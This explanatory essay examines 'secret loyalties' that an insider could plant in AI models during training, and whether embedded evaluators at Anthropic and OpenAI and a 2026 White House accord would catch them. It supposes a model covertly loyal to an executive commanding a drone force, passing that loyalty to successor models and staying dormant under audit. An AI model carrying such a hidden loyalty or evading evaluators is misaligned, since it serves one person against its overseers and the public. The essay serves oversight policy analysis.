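With AI, the formal chain of command does not reliably show who controls a force. Suppose ten generals each command 100 drones, too few to seize the capital. If all 1,000 drones run the same secretly loyal model, whoever the model is loyal to may control every one of them without appearing in the chain of command. Besides limiting how many drones each general commands, a useful rule would have to limit the share of the force that runs on any one model and the number of systems that any one company can update.

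Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power. They think government oversight and technically enforced contract terms would be harder to remove, because no one person could do it alone.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but none of the announced assessments appears to test specifically for secret loyalties.

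Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September to let embedded evaluators examine "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The pledge is relevant to secret loyalties because an insider would plant one during training. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

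Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require some redactions. METR explains in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it can then disclose that Anthropic removed information and whether its findings depended on that information.

This arrangement has already caused a dispute. A British parliamentary committee asked for an unredacted copy of METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that keeping material from the public need not mean keeping it from Parliament, and asked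 for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority matters most for secret loyalties, because a chief executive who had planted one could end METR's access before anybody found it. Ending the access would look suspicious, which is some protection, but weaker than the protection government bank examiners have, since a bank can't simply dismiss them.

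### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

In November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's work comes closest to a search for secret loyalties. Its six evaluators have four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A secretly loyal model that passed its loyalty on to the next model would be undermining its successor's alignment. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns models that covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of "unintended goals", and an executive who planted a loyalty would have intended it.

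METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from grades on its own attempts. METR's access includes samples of the model's saved versions and training attempts, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Either might come across a planted loyalty, but a narrow one could easily stay inactive in everything they examine.

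Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant its requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. If an insider had planted a secret loyalty in an internal research model, the committee could learn of it without the public finding out.

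Employees may be the best source on tampering by an executive, but the rules make it hard for them to talk privately with outside assessors. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the company must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An outside researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

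Mowshowitz adds that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Giving OpenAI that time is sensible for an ordinary security flaw, but it could warn an executive that someone had found an AI system's secret loyalty to him.

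More access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science of "auditing" is less developed than talk of it suggests, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She is writing about AI escaping control in general, but audits for secret loyalties are at a similarly early stage.

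### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed to in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

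Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The listed commitments also don't mention secret loyalties, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone checking whether its models were loyal to its chief executive.
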